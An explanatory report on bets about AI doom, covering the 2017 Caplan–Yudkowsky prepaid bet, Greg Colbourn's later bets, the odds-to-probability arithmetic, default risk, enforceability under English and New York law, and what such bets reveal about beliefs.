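# Why bets on AI doom and on the difficulty of alignment are hard to structure

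## What a bet needs before it can show what people believe

A bet on AI doom is a wager between someone who thinks artificial intelligence will probably destroy humanity and someone who thinks it will not. Few people have made one. In the best-known bet, from 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him twice that, adjusted for inflation, if humans are still around on 1 January 2030. Far more people have argued about whether such bets make sense and what to conclude when someone who predicts catastrophe declines to bet.

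### Doom, alignment and the people who disagree

Doom means that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Writers draw the boundary in different places, which changes their estimates. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critique of Yudkowsky, gives a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and a separate chance of about 8 per cent that AI brings about extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. A reader could therefore put its probability of doom at about 3 per cent or about 10 per cent, depending on whether they count the second figure. In this report, the pessimist is the party to a bet who thinks doom likely, and the optimist is the party who thinks it unlikely.

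Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) uses a narrower definition, in which a system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Under this definition, a system that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is mistaken but still aligned, while one that fully understands what people want and works towards something else is misaligned. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave the stock example of an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

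Alignment difficulty is how likely serious efforts to align a superintelligence are to fail, given that somebody builds one. (A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task.) People often confuse this with the probability of doom, but the two can differ widely. Suppose one person thinks that nine in ten attempts to align a superintelligence would fail, but gives governments an 80 per cent chance of stopping anyone from building it. Another thinks that only two in ten attempts would fail, but is sure that somebody will build it. If every failure ends in doom and nothing else does, the first person puts doom at 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, and the second at 20 per cent. They have almost nothing to bet about on doom, even though they disagree enormously about alignment.

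Most of these arguments concern the pessimist Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and his colleague Nate Soares believe that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will almost certainly die. Their critic reports that they find this about as obvious as the fact that a human would lose at chess to Stockfish, a leading chess program.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, takes the danger seriously but gives it much lower odds. Futurism quotes him as putting the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20 per cent, and as expecting a more gradual process than Yudkowsky does. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he gave about 10 per cent for a narrower outcome, in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and it turns out to be not even trying to do so. He said this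 second figure, which covers only alignment, left out most of what people normally worry about.

Caplan, the optimist, is a professor of economics at George Mason University. His method is to bet, as the title of his blog, *Bet On It*, suggests. His colleague Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok, has pressed the pessimists more about their investments than about wagers.

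### The challenge to bet

People were asking forecasters to back their predictions with money before the dispute over AI began. In a 1995 article excerpted in the quotation collection *Betting*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that Julian Simon, an optimist about population and natural resources, could not win popular or academic attention against best-selling doomsayers, and that he challenged them to bet.

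A challenge to bet is useful because both sides must first agree on precise wording and a date, which a prediction that sounded bold in conversation often lacks. Whoever is wrong then loses money. In *The Silence of the Bets*, on Bet On It, Caplan says the point is to separate thinkers who measure their words from those who speak vaguely and "feign constant vindication by events". He wants commentators to bet on their public statements or take them back.

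Bets also leave a record, which Caplan gives more weight than any single result. In Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, he concedes that one win proves little, since the winner may have been lucky, and compares a bet to a tennis match and a betting record to a ranking. His own record at the time was 14 wins out of 14. If each bet had been a coin flip, the chance of winning them all would be 1 in 16,384, though a bettor who chooses his own opponents and terms can also build a strong record from safe bets. Judging people by their betting records works badly for extinction, because the optimist wins every bet that anyone survives to settle.

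Cowen was for years sceptical, fearing that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas and holding that a person's investments are the real bets. Caplan replied, in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when others correct them, and that a portfolio covers only a narrow range of questions. A share index fund is a bet on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and much else at once, and only to the extent that these affect share prices.

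Caplan and Cowen make much the same complaint about AI pessimists. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, which he thinks they would do if they took their view seriously. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, on Marginal Revolution, Cowen (2026) asks them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if share prices fall below a set level. He argues that many, perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios include an earlier catastrophe in which the puts would pay out before everyone dies. If nothing happens, the money was an insurance premium. He suspects that worried people do not buy puts because, deep down, they do not expect things to go so badly.

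*You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom on meeting a computer science professor who had told a festival audience that AI had a 99 per cent chance of making humanity extinct within about ten years. Bloom asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the question. A belief that strong should affect how a person lives, and it is reasonable to ask how, though one professor's evasion is weak evidence about anyone else.

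Some pessimists reject outright the demand that they bet against the market. The writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, expects AI to boost the economy enormously but also sees a real risk that it kills everyone. On that view, the bet would probably lose money, and it would be pointless if AI did kill everyone. Some pessimists also put money into the market. Matthew Yglesias reports in Slow Boring that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly to buy.

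### From odds to a probability

An ordinary bet might be about whether a town's new bridge will open by June. Ann stakes £1 that it will, Ben stakes £4 that it will not, and the winner takes both stakes. The odds are the ratio of what Ann could win to what she could lose, here 4 to 1.

Let *p* be the probability that the bridge opens in time. Ann gains £4 with probability *p* and loses £1 with probability 1 − *p*, so her average gain is 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1. That is zero when *p* is 0.2, so her break-even probability is 20 per cent, at which she has no reason either to take the bet or to refuse it. For any stake *s* and possible winnings *w*, the break-even probability is *s*/(*s* + *w*). Ben, who risks £4 to win £1, breaks even when he is 80 per cent sure that the bridge will be late, which also means a 20 per cent chance that it opens in time.

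So their agreement to bet shows only that Ann's probability is above 20 per cent and Ben's is below it. Ann's could be 25 per cent or 95 per cent. To find out which, someone would have to worsen her terms until she was indifferent between taking the bet and declining it. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti turned this procedure into a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens.

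Being willing to take either side of a bet is a severe test of belief. Tabarrok applied it in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012), after the forecaster Nate Silver had offered a bet to a critic of his election model. Silver's model then gave Barack Obama a 75 to 80 per cent chance of winning, or odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 on. Tabarrok pointed out that someone who believes that figure should be willing to let a coin toss decide which side of a modest bet they take at those odds.

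His title rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose Ann says there is an 80 per cent chance that the bridge will open on time. At odds that match her claim, she would risk £4 to win £1. If she believes this, she expects to break even. If she privately thinks the chance is 10 per cent, she expects to lose £3.50 by bluffing.

### When the odds reveal belief

All of this assumes that Ann and Ben will both be there to collect, and that the loser will pay. Suppose Ann suspects there is a one in four chance that Ben won't pay if he loses. Her expected winnings fall from 4*p* to 3*p*, and her break-even probability rises from 20 to 25 per cent, although her opinion of the bridge has not changed. This danger is usually called counterparty risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, some philosophers conclude that a betting price only ever measures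 the chance that an event happens and somebody pays the prize, not the chance of the event alone.

The money must also be worth about the same to each of them whichever way the bet goes. Suppose the bridge will make Ann rich, so that an extra pound means half as much to her once it opens. Her £4 would then be worth only what £2 is worth to her now, and she would need a probability of one third before the bet was attractive. If winnings kept only a twentieth of their value, she would need 83 per cent. If they kept none, she would have no reason to bet even if she were certain of winning. According to the encyclopedia, a man in Britain placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. He could not have spent the money, so the size of the prize doesn't show what he believed.

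Somebody also has to be able to say who won. "Open" might mean that the mayor has cut a ribbon or that the first lorry has crossed, and if Ann and Ben have not settled which, each is betting partly on how the judge will interpret the word. The blog Strange Loop Canon makes an identified resolution one of the basic requirements for bets on AI catastrophe. If nobody could ever verify the event, a bet on it cannot reveal anyone's probability.

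A long wait also raises the probability Ann needs to break even. If she must hand over her £1 now for a chance of £5 in ten years, she gives up what the pound would have earned elsewhere. At 7 per cent a year it would have grown to about £1.97, so she needs a probability of about 39 per cent instead of 20 per cent. A bet that settles so late is also a poor source of information, because everyone has to decide what to do about the bridge before the result is known.

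The last requirement is that neither of them has another reason to bet. Ann may own the ferry that the bridge will put out of business. She could then sensibly take Ben's bet even if she gave the bridge only a 15 per cent chance, since the £4 would come just when she needed it. The economics blogger Noah Smith made this objection to Tabarrok in a post excerpted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*. He argued that the risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor owns, so a bet that offsets another risk need not reveal a belief. Caplan replied, in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, that ordinary people betting on inflation think about inflation, not their whole portfolio.

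Caplan is probably right about small sums, since hardly anyone insures against anything with $100. But a person may make a small public bet to look brave or to draw attention to a cause. Smith and Cowen also worried about this.

A bet on doom breaks or strains every one of these conditions:

- Collecting: a pessimist who wins because humanity has died out is dead.
- The worth of money: after extinction it buys nothing.
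- Judging: extinction leaves no judge, and the parties may never agree on whether a lesser disaster counts.
- Timing: the answer may be years or decades away, and a pessimist can be right about doom and wrong about the date.
- Payment: if the optimist pays in advance to get round the first problem, he must trust the pessimist to repay him years later.
- Motive: the people who make these bets are often public advocates, and the bet itself is publicity.

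## Paying the pessimist first: the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet and its successors

An ordinary bet on doom gives a pessimist nothing to win, because he can't collect after extinction. If he stakes $100 on AI killing everyone by 2030, he either dies or loses the $100, so he should refuse the bet at any odds, however sure he is of doom.

A prepaid bet gets round this by having the optimist hand over his stake at the start. The pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives to an agreed date. If the pessimist is right, he has had the use of the money before the world ends, which Caplan describes as extra spending money "during the Last Days". Nobody has to judge the bet or pay out afterwards, because the pessimist already has his winnings.

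The arrangement is awkward partly because it looks very much like a loan, with the pessimist receiving money now and returning it later with a premium. It is also awkward because he thinks he may well be dead before the repayment date.

### The terms of the 2017 bet

Yudkowsky wrote the terms of the bet, and Caplan published them in January 2017 after sending him $100 by PayPal. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030, Greenwich Mean Time. If any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then, Caplan wins. Caplan would gladly have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in that case either.

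The adjustment follows the American consumer price index, the official measure of what households pay for goods and services. If prices rose by 40 per cent over the life of the bet, Yudkowsky would owe $280. He also specified that if the government retires or changes the index, or if it becomes "totally bogus", the two men will agree on another measure or ask a third party to choose one. The aim is for Caplan to get back twice what he paid in real terms.

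Either man could die of a cause unrelated to AI during the bet's thirteen years. If Caplan dies, Yudkowsky owes the money to whoever has the best claim to be Caplan's heir. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt, but only if that person has inherited more than $200 from him.

Another term, which explains why the bet exists, required Caplan to mention in his announcement that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to that end. Yudkowsky explained in a comment under the announcement that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not become president. Caplan had won every bet he made. So Yudkowsky asked to bet him that AI would destroy the world before 2030, in the joking hope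 that Caplan would win again.

Yudkowsky therefore warned readers that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance" on his part. He added that survival until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck. That suggests a gloomy outlook, but it isn't a probability, so anyone who cites the bet as Yudkowsky's forecast of doom by 2030 is claiming more than he did.

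We can't learn much from the sum either. One commenter, Silas Barta, remarked that neither man was risking much, because the stake was so small compared with what each would earn over the period. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky obviously wanted to lose, which makes it even harder to infer his beliefs from the terms.

Yudkowsky had made at least one prepaid bet before this. A commenter called entirelyuseless wrote under the same announcement that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky will pay him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates an unaligned superintelligence and the world survives it. The bet has no deadline and Yudkowsky owes nothing unless somebody builds the machine, so the two sides needed a view only on what it would do and not on when it would arrive. For the same reason, the optimist could wait for the rest of his life without winning or losing.

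### Colbourn's three bets

Greg Colbourn, a pessimist, made all of the larger prepaid bets, which came later. He supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. By 2024 he had spent about a year offering on the social network X to take money immediately and return twice as much in five years.

His first substantial bet was with Vasco Grilo, who had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety but had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) writes that Colbourn thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, was at most five years away and had about a 90 per cent chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

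Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must transfer €20,000 in January 2028 to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses. The sum rises with American consumer prices from April 2024, although it is in euros. If Grilo can no longer choose, the money goes to the organisation he last named, which at the time of the bet was The Humane League, an animal charity.

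In March 2025 an online forum contributor writing as "bruce" made a smaller arrangement with Colbourn and published a template for others to copy, *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025). bruce reports giving $5,000 to PauseAI US, the charity Colbourn had picked. Colbourn promised to pay back a total of $7,500 in two instalments. The third bet came in 2026, when Caplan paid Colbourn $250 on the same terms he had given Yudkowsky.

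| Bet | Optimist pays first | Pessimist repays, adjusted for inflation | Due | Pessimist owes the money if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | Non-aligned AI has not ended the world |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000, to PauseAI | €20,000, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses | January 2028 | Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027 |
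| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000, to PauseAI US | $3,125, then $4,375, to bruce or a charity of bruce's choice | July 2026 and January 2028 | More than one billion biological humans are alive on each date |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | Same terms as in 2017 |

The first instalment to bruce was due in July 2026, when far more than a billion people were alive. Neither party appears to have said publicly whether Colbourn paid it. A confirmed payment would be useful evidence because it was the first repayment due under any of the four bets in the table. Colbourn next owes money in January 2028, to both Grilo and bruce. The two debts come to about $26,000 before inflation, at the exchange rate Grilo used in 2024.

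Caplan writes that nobody except Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with him until Colbourn did in 2026. But Colbourn said in 2024 that he had already tried to interest Caplan, without success. Several people commenting under Grilo's post offered to bet against Colbourn, one of them for up to six figures, and Colbourn said he would go as high as $250,000. He held back partly because it was hard to guarantee that he would pay, and partly because he would have preferred an opponent who thought the whole danger was nonsense. Most of the offers came from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, and many of them already worry about AI.

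That preference reflects Colbourn's reasons for betting, which have little to do with enjoying the last years before doom. He thinks money now would help PauseAI much more than twice as much would in 2028. He also hopes his investments, which include start-ups and cryptocurrency, will more than double if the world survives. Above all, he wants to show that he is serious, and he says it would be a win to persuade even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he does.

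A commenter under Grilo's post thought it slightly harmful to accept a losing bet for publicity. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, since he thought he had about an even chance of never having to repay. Both have a point. Colbourn's willingness to owe €20,000 is better evidence of sincere worry than a $100 bet made as a joke, but he also wanted attention, and the terms don't show how much worse a deal he accepted to get it.

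### Why a pessimist might not repay

Most lenders can count on the borrower wanting something from the future, such as a good reputation or another loan, but a pessimist expects to have less of a future than other borrowers do. If he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that everyone will be dead before the repayment date, he must also think there is at least a 60 per cent chance that any money he saves for it will be wasted. He may therefore have no savings when repayment is due, even if he honestly intends to pay.

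The pessimist may also decide not to pay. One commenter under Grilo's post, addressed there as Sasha, argued that a pessimist would have both selfish and unselfish reasons to default. A damaged reputation for a couple of years matters little to someone who expects extinction soon after. And if the money might help prevent extinction, it seems crazy to save it for a creditor instead of spending it on that and repairing his reputation in the unlikely event that everyone survives. Sasha was interested in making such bets as an optimist but saw the risk of default as a main reason to be wary of them.

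Colbourn replied that he thought doom was perhaps 60 per cent likely, and that he would honour the bet even if he thought the figure was above 90 per cent. He blamed the danger on people who damage what everyone shares for short-term gain. There is no reason to doubt this moral commitment, but an optimist who relies on it is trusting Colbourn's character, and the bet gives the optimist no protection if he has misjudged him.

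Grilo tried to quantify the problem. If he had left his money in a global share fund earning 5 per cent a year above inflation, it would have grown by about 20 per cent by January 2028. Since Colbourn owes him double, Grilo comes out ahead if he expects to receive at least 60 per cent of the promised sum. He expected 90 per cent. The 10 per cent shortfall he expected is more than 250,000 times the chance of extinction he allowed for over the same period, so he was betting almost entirely on whether Colbourn would pay rather than on AI.

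Grilo was confident partly because Colbourn had taken the bet for altruistic motives, and partly because he expected the world to look about as dangerous in late 2027 as it did in 2024, so Colbourn would be no more desperate. The second reason is weaker, because it assumes Grilo's own view of AI. If AI progress frightens Colbourn further in the meantime, he will have more reason to spend the money on PauseAI just when Grilo needs him to save it. A commenter called Sam made a similar point to Caplan in 2017, suggesting that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor depended on how strongly he believed in the danger.

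The temptation to default continues after the deadline passes. A pessimist who expected doom by 2028 may conclude, when it hasn't happened, that he was wrong by a year or two. He then owes the money while he still thinks it could do more good elsewhere.

The main danger for small bets is probably that nobody will settle them. Ted Sanders, another commenter on the 2017 bet, thought its value depended most on whether the two men or their estates would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle.

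Making the first payment a donation makes a default less bad for Grilo. If Colbourn never pays, Grilo's €10,000 will still have gone to a group that works on a problem he used to fund, which is better than having funded a stranger's personal spending. He said that the payment felt like making a big donation, which he was used to, and that this helped him justify the agreement to his family. But the donation doesn't make Colbourn any more likely to pay, since PauseAI has the money and Colbourn has to find the €20,000 himself.

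### Reputation, a house, escrow and smart contracts

Colbourn considered several ways to reassure a creditor. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said was worth more to him than the sums at stake, but he accepted that he couldn't expect strangers to take his word for it. Reputation works best between people who already know each other or belong to a community where news of a default would spread. That may be one reason he attracted so many effective altruists when he was looking for sceptics.

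Colbourn also considered offering his house as collateral. He owns a rental house in England and said that in the worst case he could sell it to settle a bet. A house is attractive as security because the pessimist can keep using it or renting it out until the debt falls due. But Colbourn had been told that such a contract would probably be unenforceable, and an optimist who was ready to bet up to $10,000 had made this kind of security a condition.

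Escrow avoids the need to take anyone's house, but both sides must agree on a third party they trust to hold the money and release it on the agreed date. Colbourn, who prefers to keep his wealth in cryptocurrency, also didn't like having money tied up. Commenters under Grilo's post credit Yudkowsky with a more basic objection: if the pessimist has to lock away the repayment at the start, he no longer gains anything from the bet.

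Suppose a pessimist has $20,000. An optimist pays him $10,000, and he puts his own $20,000 in escrow. If the world ends, he will have had $10,000 to spend in his last years instead of $20,000. If the world survives, the optimist gets the $20,000 and the pessimist is left with $10,000, so he is worse off either way. If he wanted to help PauseAI, he could have given it $10,000 of his own money and kept the rest.

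Colbourn answered that he never planned to spend everything. He gave the world about an even chance of lasting more than five years, so he meant to keep about half of his wealth for the long term. If he locks up money he would have left untouched, the bet still gives him an extra $10,000 to use now. His answer works only for a pessimist who has savings to spare and thinks he may live to need them. Someone certain of doom would want to spend everything, which escrow would prevent, so escrow protects the optimist best when the pessimist is less certain.

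Colbourn's last option was a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds digital money and pays it out when set conditions are met. This removes the human third party, though both sides must trust the program. It also requires a much larger deposit, because the price of cryptocurrency can collapse. If the parties want $20,000 to remain after a fall of 75 per cent, the pessimist must lock up $80,000. He gets back whatever he doesn't owe, but he can't use any of it for years.

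In all these schemes, the more of the repayment money the pessimist can spend, the more he gains from the bet and the less safe the optimist feels. Using a house he would keep anyway as collateral comes closest to satisfying both, so it matters whether a court would enforce the agreement.

### Wagers in court and the gift deed

Whether such a bet is enforceable depends on the country. In Great Britain, courts long treated wagers as void, but since September 2007, section 335 of the Gambling Act 2005 has provided that a contract's connection with gambling does not prevent its enforcement. If Colbourn's doubts about using his English house came from the old rule, they were out of date. A judge could still find that two acquaintances meant their bet to bind them in honour only. A legal mortgage also requires a deed and an entry in the land register, and a court might regard the arrangement as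 a loan secured on property, which would bring in the rules on mortgage lending.

New York takes the opposite approach. Section 5-401 of its General Obligations Law makes it unlawful to bet on any "unknown or contingent event whatever", which includes the end of the world, and contracts for money staked in this way are void. Another section of the law allows a person who has paid a stake to sue to get it back. An optimist in New York might therefore recover his original payment but not the extra money he thought he had won.

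The conditional gift deed that bruce published is meant to avoid being classed as a wager. One person makes a donation, and the other separately promises a future gift, on condition that enough people are alive to make the promise worth keeping. In English law and systems derived from it, a simple promise to give someone money is not binding, because the giver gets nothing in return. A promise made in a deed, a formal document that the giver signs before a witness, can still be binding. With a deed, a court may therefore recognise an agreement that would otherwise depend on trust.

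The deed may also prove unenforceable, because a judge who reads the two gifts together could decide that each was given in exchange for the other and treat them as a bet or a loan. The template's author, who is not a lawyer, says that it is obviously no guarantee and describes it as the most accessible option rather than the one most likely to stand up in court. Even a perfect deed would only give the optimist the right to sue, and a lawsuit over $4,375 could easily cost more than it recovered.

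The two instalments may be the more useful innovation. With a single payment in January 2028, bruce would have waited almost three years to learn whether Colbourn pays his debts. With an instalment due in July 2026, bruce finds out after 16 months, with more than half of the money still to come.

### Offering a choice instead of a debt

The repayment problem disappears if the pessimist never owes anything. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment of this kind, run in May 2011 with followers of Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California. Camping had announced that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May, and his followers believed money would be useless after that date. For comparison, the researchers recruited Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but do not claim to know when it will come.

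The researchers offered each person $5 immediately or a larger sum in four weeks, after the predicted end. Participants looked at 50 amounts between $1 and $500 and circled every one they would prefer later to $5 now. One coin toss, or four, determined whether the choice would count. If it did, the researchers drew one of the amounts at random. Participants who had circled that amount received a cheque for it, dated four weeks ahead, and the others received a $5 cheque they could use immediately. Because the draw set the amount, nobody could get a better offer by overstating or understating their patience.

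Half of the Adventists would wait for $7 or less. Of the 23 followers of Camping, all but one turned down every sum below $500. The typical Adventist valued a dollar in four weeks at about 71 cents now. If a follower of Camping was equally impatient and only just willing to wait for $500, he must have thought there was about a 1.4 per cent chance that he could still use the money (5 ÷ (0.71 × 500)). That implies he was at least 98.6 per cent sure of the prophecy. The sample was small, and about half of the people approached declined to take part, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap between the two groups.

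This method avoids several weaknesses of prepaid bets. The believers risked no money of their own and had nothing to repay, so their honesty and savings didn't matter. They chose in private, so they had no audience to impress. The Adventists' willingness to wait for a couple of extra dollars suggests people trusted the researchers to honour the later cheques.

A sponsor could make AI pessimists a similar offer, say $100 now or $1,000 in 2030, and place the larger sum in escrow. This wouldn't tie up any of the pessimist's own money. But the sponsor would have to pay whichever option people chose, so this would be funded research rather than a bet an optimist could profit from. The delay would also be much longer than four weeks, and a pessimist might take the $100 either because he expects the world to end or because he needs the money now.

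## What the price of a doom bet reveals

When Caplan announced the 2017 bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to pay back his mortgage either if the world ended. Sumner could see the point of two well-known intellectuals going on record with their predictions, but he wrote that without the public debate "it's really just a loan".

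Caplan had half conceded this when he announced the bet, calling it primarily a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5 per cent a year. At that rate, he could have doubled his $100 by 2030 without the bet. He thought such a rise in rates highly unlikely, but still vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

If a prepaid bet is a loan, its price is an interest rate, and people agree to high interest rates for many reasons besides fear of extinction. We need to know what a pessimist does with the money and where else she could have borrowed it before we can infer anything about her beliefs from the bet's terms.

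### The interest rate in each bet

Caplan's figure is the yearly rate *r* at which money doubles in 13 years. Solving 100 × (1 + *r*)^13 = 200 gives *r* = 2^(1/13) − 1, or 5.48 per cent. It is a real rate because Yudkowsky's repayment is adjusted for inflation.

Colbourn pays a much higher rate, because he promised to double the money in far less time. Grilo counted 3.67 years from his payment to January 2028, which makes the rate 20.8 per cent. bruce asked for one and a half times the original sum but wanted part of it after 16 months, which comes to almost the same rate, 20.7 per cent. Caplan's second bet runs for less than four years, so Colbourn is paying him at least 19 per cent.

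Caplan noticed the difference and called the 2026 bet a much better deal for him than the first. He added that pessimists should take the opposite view, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected in 2017. At the 2017 interest rate, Colbourn would owe about $300 in 2030 for his $250, but he agreed to pay $500. Perhaps he is far more worried about the next few years than Yudkowsky was about the 13 years from 2017. Or he may have just accepted the old terms and date, as Caplan describes it.

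### A pessimist who spends the money

Suppose a pessimist receives $1 now and owes $2, adjusted for inflation, after *T* years. She assigns probability *q* to doom before then and intends to repay if the world survives. She spends the dollar immediately and will repay out of later income. She discounts future money at a real rate of *d* a year, so for her, paying $2 after *T* years is equivalent to paying $2/(1 + *d*)^*T* today.

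She will have to make that payment only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − *q*. Her expected cost is (1 − *q*) × 2/(1 + *d*)^*T*, and she gains if this is less than the $1 she received. Rearranging, she gains if

*q* > 1 − (1 + *d*)^*T*/2.

A pessimist who discounts at 2 per cent needs to put the probability of doom above 35 per cent for the 2017 bet to be worth taking. For Grilo's 2024 bet with Colbourn, the threshold is about 40 per cent at a 5 per cent discount rate.

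| Bet | Years to repayment | Real interest a year | Break-even *q* at *d* = 2% | at *d* = 5% | at *d* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% | gains at any *q* |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.67 | 20.8% | 46% | 40% | 29% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | under 4 | at least 19% | about 46% | about 40% | about 30% |

The 2017 figure depends heavily on how impatient she is. If she discounts at 5 per cent instead of 2, her break-even probability drops from 35 per cent to 6. If her discount rate is above 5.5 per cent, she should take the money even if she thinks doom is impossible, and many people with credit card debt would be glad to borrow at that rate. The shorter bets are better evidence, because a little ordinary impatience doesn't explain much of a 20 per cent interest rate.

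In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo calculated Colbourn's expected gain without discounting. Colbourn received €10,000 and faced an even chance of losing €20,000, so his expected gain was zero. Grilo added that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, which made the expected gain slightly negative. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same beliefs would have given him a small expected gain.

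### Why *q* often cancels out

This assumes that the bet is the only way she can get the money, but she could also borrow from a bank, which couldn't collect after doom either. Zach Stein-Perlman objected under Grilo's post that Colbourn could do strictly better by borrowing 10,000 elsewhere, giving it to PauseAI and paying back about 15,000 in four years.

If the bank charges a real rate *i*, her expected repayment is (1 − *q*) × (1 + *i*)^*T*. Under the bet it is (1 − *q*) × 2. The factor 1 − *q* cancels when she compares the two, so she should take whichever debt is smaller, whether she thinks the chance of doom is 1 per cent or 90 per cent. Stein-Perlman concluded that the market for Colbourn's bet was really the market for four-year personal loans.

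A commenter called Jason had already suggested that Colbourn borrow against his house from a bank. In a reply quoted in the same discussion, Colbourn said banks wouldn't lend to him. He had failed to get a mortgage on the property because lenders considered income but not assets, and he had only a small, irregular income from renting it out. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10 per cent, but the rate might rise above 15 per cent over five years, and the lender might fail while holding his collateral.

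He said these loans might not be much cheaper than the bet. But over the term of his bet with Grilo, a €10,000 loan would grow to about €14,200 at 10 per cent interest, or about €16,700 at 15 per cent, while he owes Grilo €20,000 plus inflation. The bet did give him money without collateral. For a crypto loan, he would have had to lock up cryptocurrency worth more than the loan, and he might have had to add more after a crash.

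Grilo thought, rightly, that a pessimist should borrow from banks until further loans cost as much as the bet, and then take the bet as well. Once the pessimist has used up her cheaper credit, she is choosing between the bet and no extra money, so the break-even formula applies and *q* matters again.

It doesn't apply if she saves the money to repay the debt. Suppose she invests the dollar at a real return *r*. If the world ends, she dies with the money unspent and has gained nothing. If it survives, she has (1 + *r*)^*T* and owes 2. Her expected gain is (1 − *q*) × [(1 + *r*)^*T* − 2], which is positive only if her investment more than doubles. A higher *q* makes the gain or loss smaller but doesn't change its sign.

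Escrow makes this outcome unavoidable, but a cautious pessimist who chooses to set the money aside gets the same result. One commenter on Grilo's post argued that a doom bet couldn't be good for a pessimist unless she planned to spend all her money before the debt fell due, or was really betting on high returns to capital. He thought people should have looked at how much she consumed instead of how much money she held.

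He overstated it slightly. She doesn't have to spend everything, only more than she would have spent without the bet. Another commenter pointed out that she can also repay out of future wages, though an optimist would then be relying on her to earn them. Repaying from wages works better for a salaried programmer than for someone like Colbourn, who lives on investments. He said he would get the high returns he hoped for if one in ten of his start-up investments succeeded. A person with no fear of AI at all could borrow at 20 per cent in the hope of such returns.

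So a prepaid bet is good evidence of a high *q* if the pessimist spends the money on something she wants before doom, has no cheaper credit left, and intends to repay out of income she will still have. Even then, it shows only that her *q* is above the break-even figure. Colbourn's donation to PauseAI was immediate and his credit was poor, so his bet is more informative than most. But his hopes for his investments and his wish for publicity gave him other reasons to accept the terms.

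### What the optimist's acceptance shows

The optimist compares the repayment with what his money would have earned elsewhere. If he could earn *d* a year and expects to be repaid with probability *π*, he gains when 2*π* > (1 + *d*)^*T*. Grilo derived his 60 per cent threshold this way.

At a shared discount rate of 5 per cent, both sides expect to gain if Colbourn puts doom above 40 per cent and Grilo puts his chance of repayment above 60 per cent. They don't have to split the difference between their probabilities of doom, as they might in an ordinary bet at fair odds, because almost four years of interest on the money covers part of that gap.

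Grilo loses his stake whether Colbourn defaults or everyone dies. By accepting, he showed only that he put the combined risk below 40 per cent. He thought extinction almost impossible, but someone who gave it a 30 per cent chance by 2028 and trusted Colbourn completely would also have accepted. Many of the people who offered to bet against Colbourn were already worried about AI, so taking Grilo's side of such a bet does not show that someone dismisses the danger.

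We can infer even less about Caplan's views from the 2017 bet. At a real return of 2 per cent, $200 in 2030 was worth about $155 in 2017, so if he was sure of collecting, he paid $100 for a promise worth $155. A commenter asked him what present value he put on the bet, and readers would have learned more about his views from an answer than from the bet itself.

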